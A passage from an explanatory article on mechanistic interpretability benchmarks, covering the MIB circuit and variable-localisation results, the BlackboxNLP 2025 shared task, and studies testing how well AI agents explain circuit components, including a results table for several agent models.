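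MIB's main text gives no correlation between the two kinds of ranking, but its published scores are enough to estimate one roughly. Across the ten methods scored on all three networks, the rank correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 is about zero, or about 0.35 without exact patching. Between the known circuit and Qwen it is about 0.65, higher than the 0.47 between the two language models. So the artificial network is not an obvious outlier, and the ranking seems to depend on which network researchers choose. Ten methods and one known circuit are too few to conclude much more. The scores also measure different things, since a method can find a circuit that behaves like the model without finding the listed edges. And exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its scores.

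MIB's other track tests how well tools locate a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search did best, partly because it is trained on the proposed program's predictions. Sparse autoencoder entries did no better than ordinary neurons. For the position variable in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy across layers was 77% for alignment search, 66% for neurons and 58% for autoencoder entries.

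A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from averaging several methods' scores and from dropping edges whose effect changes sign between samples of the data. None of the new circuit methods has a score on the known circuit, so the competition results don't show whether these methods would also recover true edges.

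One of its measures averages f, and the combined method scored 2.43 on that measure for GPT-2. The method's circuits gave the right answer a much larger advantage than the whole model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but they do not describe the model faithfully.

The winning entries for locating variables added non-linear functions to alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible mappings can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed. For the carry variable, the only new method with a score did no better than the original alignment search.

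### AI agents as interpreters

After a circuit is found, someone still has to work out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests whether AI agents can do this, using 84 InterpBench networks with 163 circuit parts. The agent receives the circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each part, it writes code to inspect the activations, proposes a role and tests the proposal with an intervention, with up to three attempts. It then chooses one of five labels, describes the part in words and states the network's task.

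The researchers also tried three of the agents on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers, after using interventions to work out the roles of its ten parts.

| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama parts explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
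| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

An agent that always chose the label "mapper" would score 44%, because 72 of the 163 parts have that label. Identifying the task doesn't require looking inside the network either. In a comparison on 31 tasks, the general coding agent Claude Code identified as many tasks as the specialised agent. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the tasks, and in four it never loaded the network.

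Gemini had the best descriptions on the small networks and by far the worst on Llama. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Some parts of the Llama circuit make this mistake easy because they seem to contain the answer but hardly affect it. Every listed part of the InterpBench circuits has a function, so these circuits can't be used to test whether an agent recognises a part that has none. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the gap between one correct explanation and eight is unlikely to be due to chance.

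Researchers can instead grade agents against what human experts have published about real models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six circuits with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent came fairly close to the experts' findings, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

Claude could also list from memory the attention heads in the well-known GPT-2 naming circuit and their roles. To test whether it relied on this knowledge, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the results it received. Its scores fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Claude evidently used the results, but memory may have helped when less of the data was scrambled.

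The experts can be wrong too. They had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token" head, but the agent disagreed. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the GPT-2 circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The score measures only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads but described their job wrongly would score the same as one that described it correctly.
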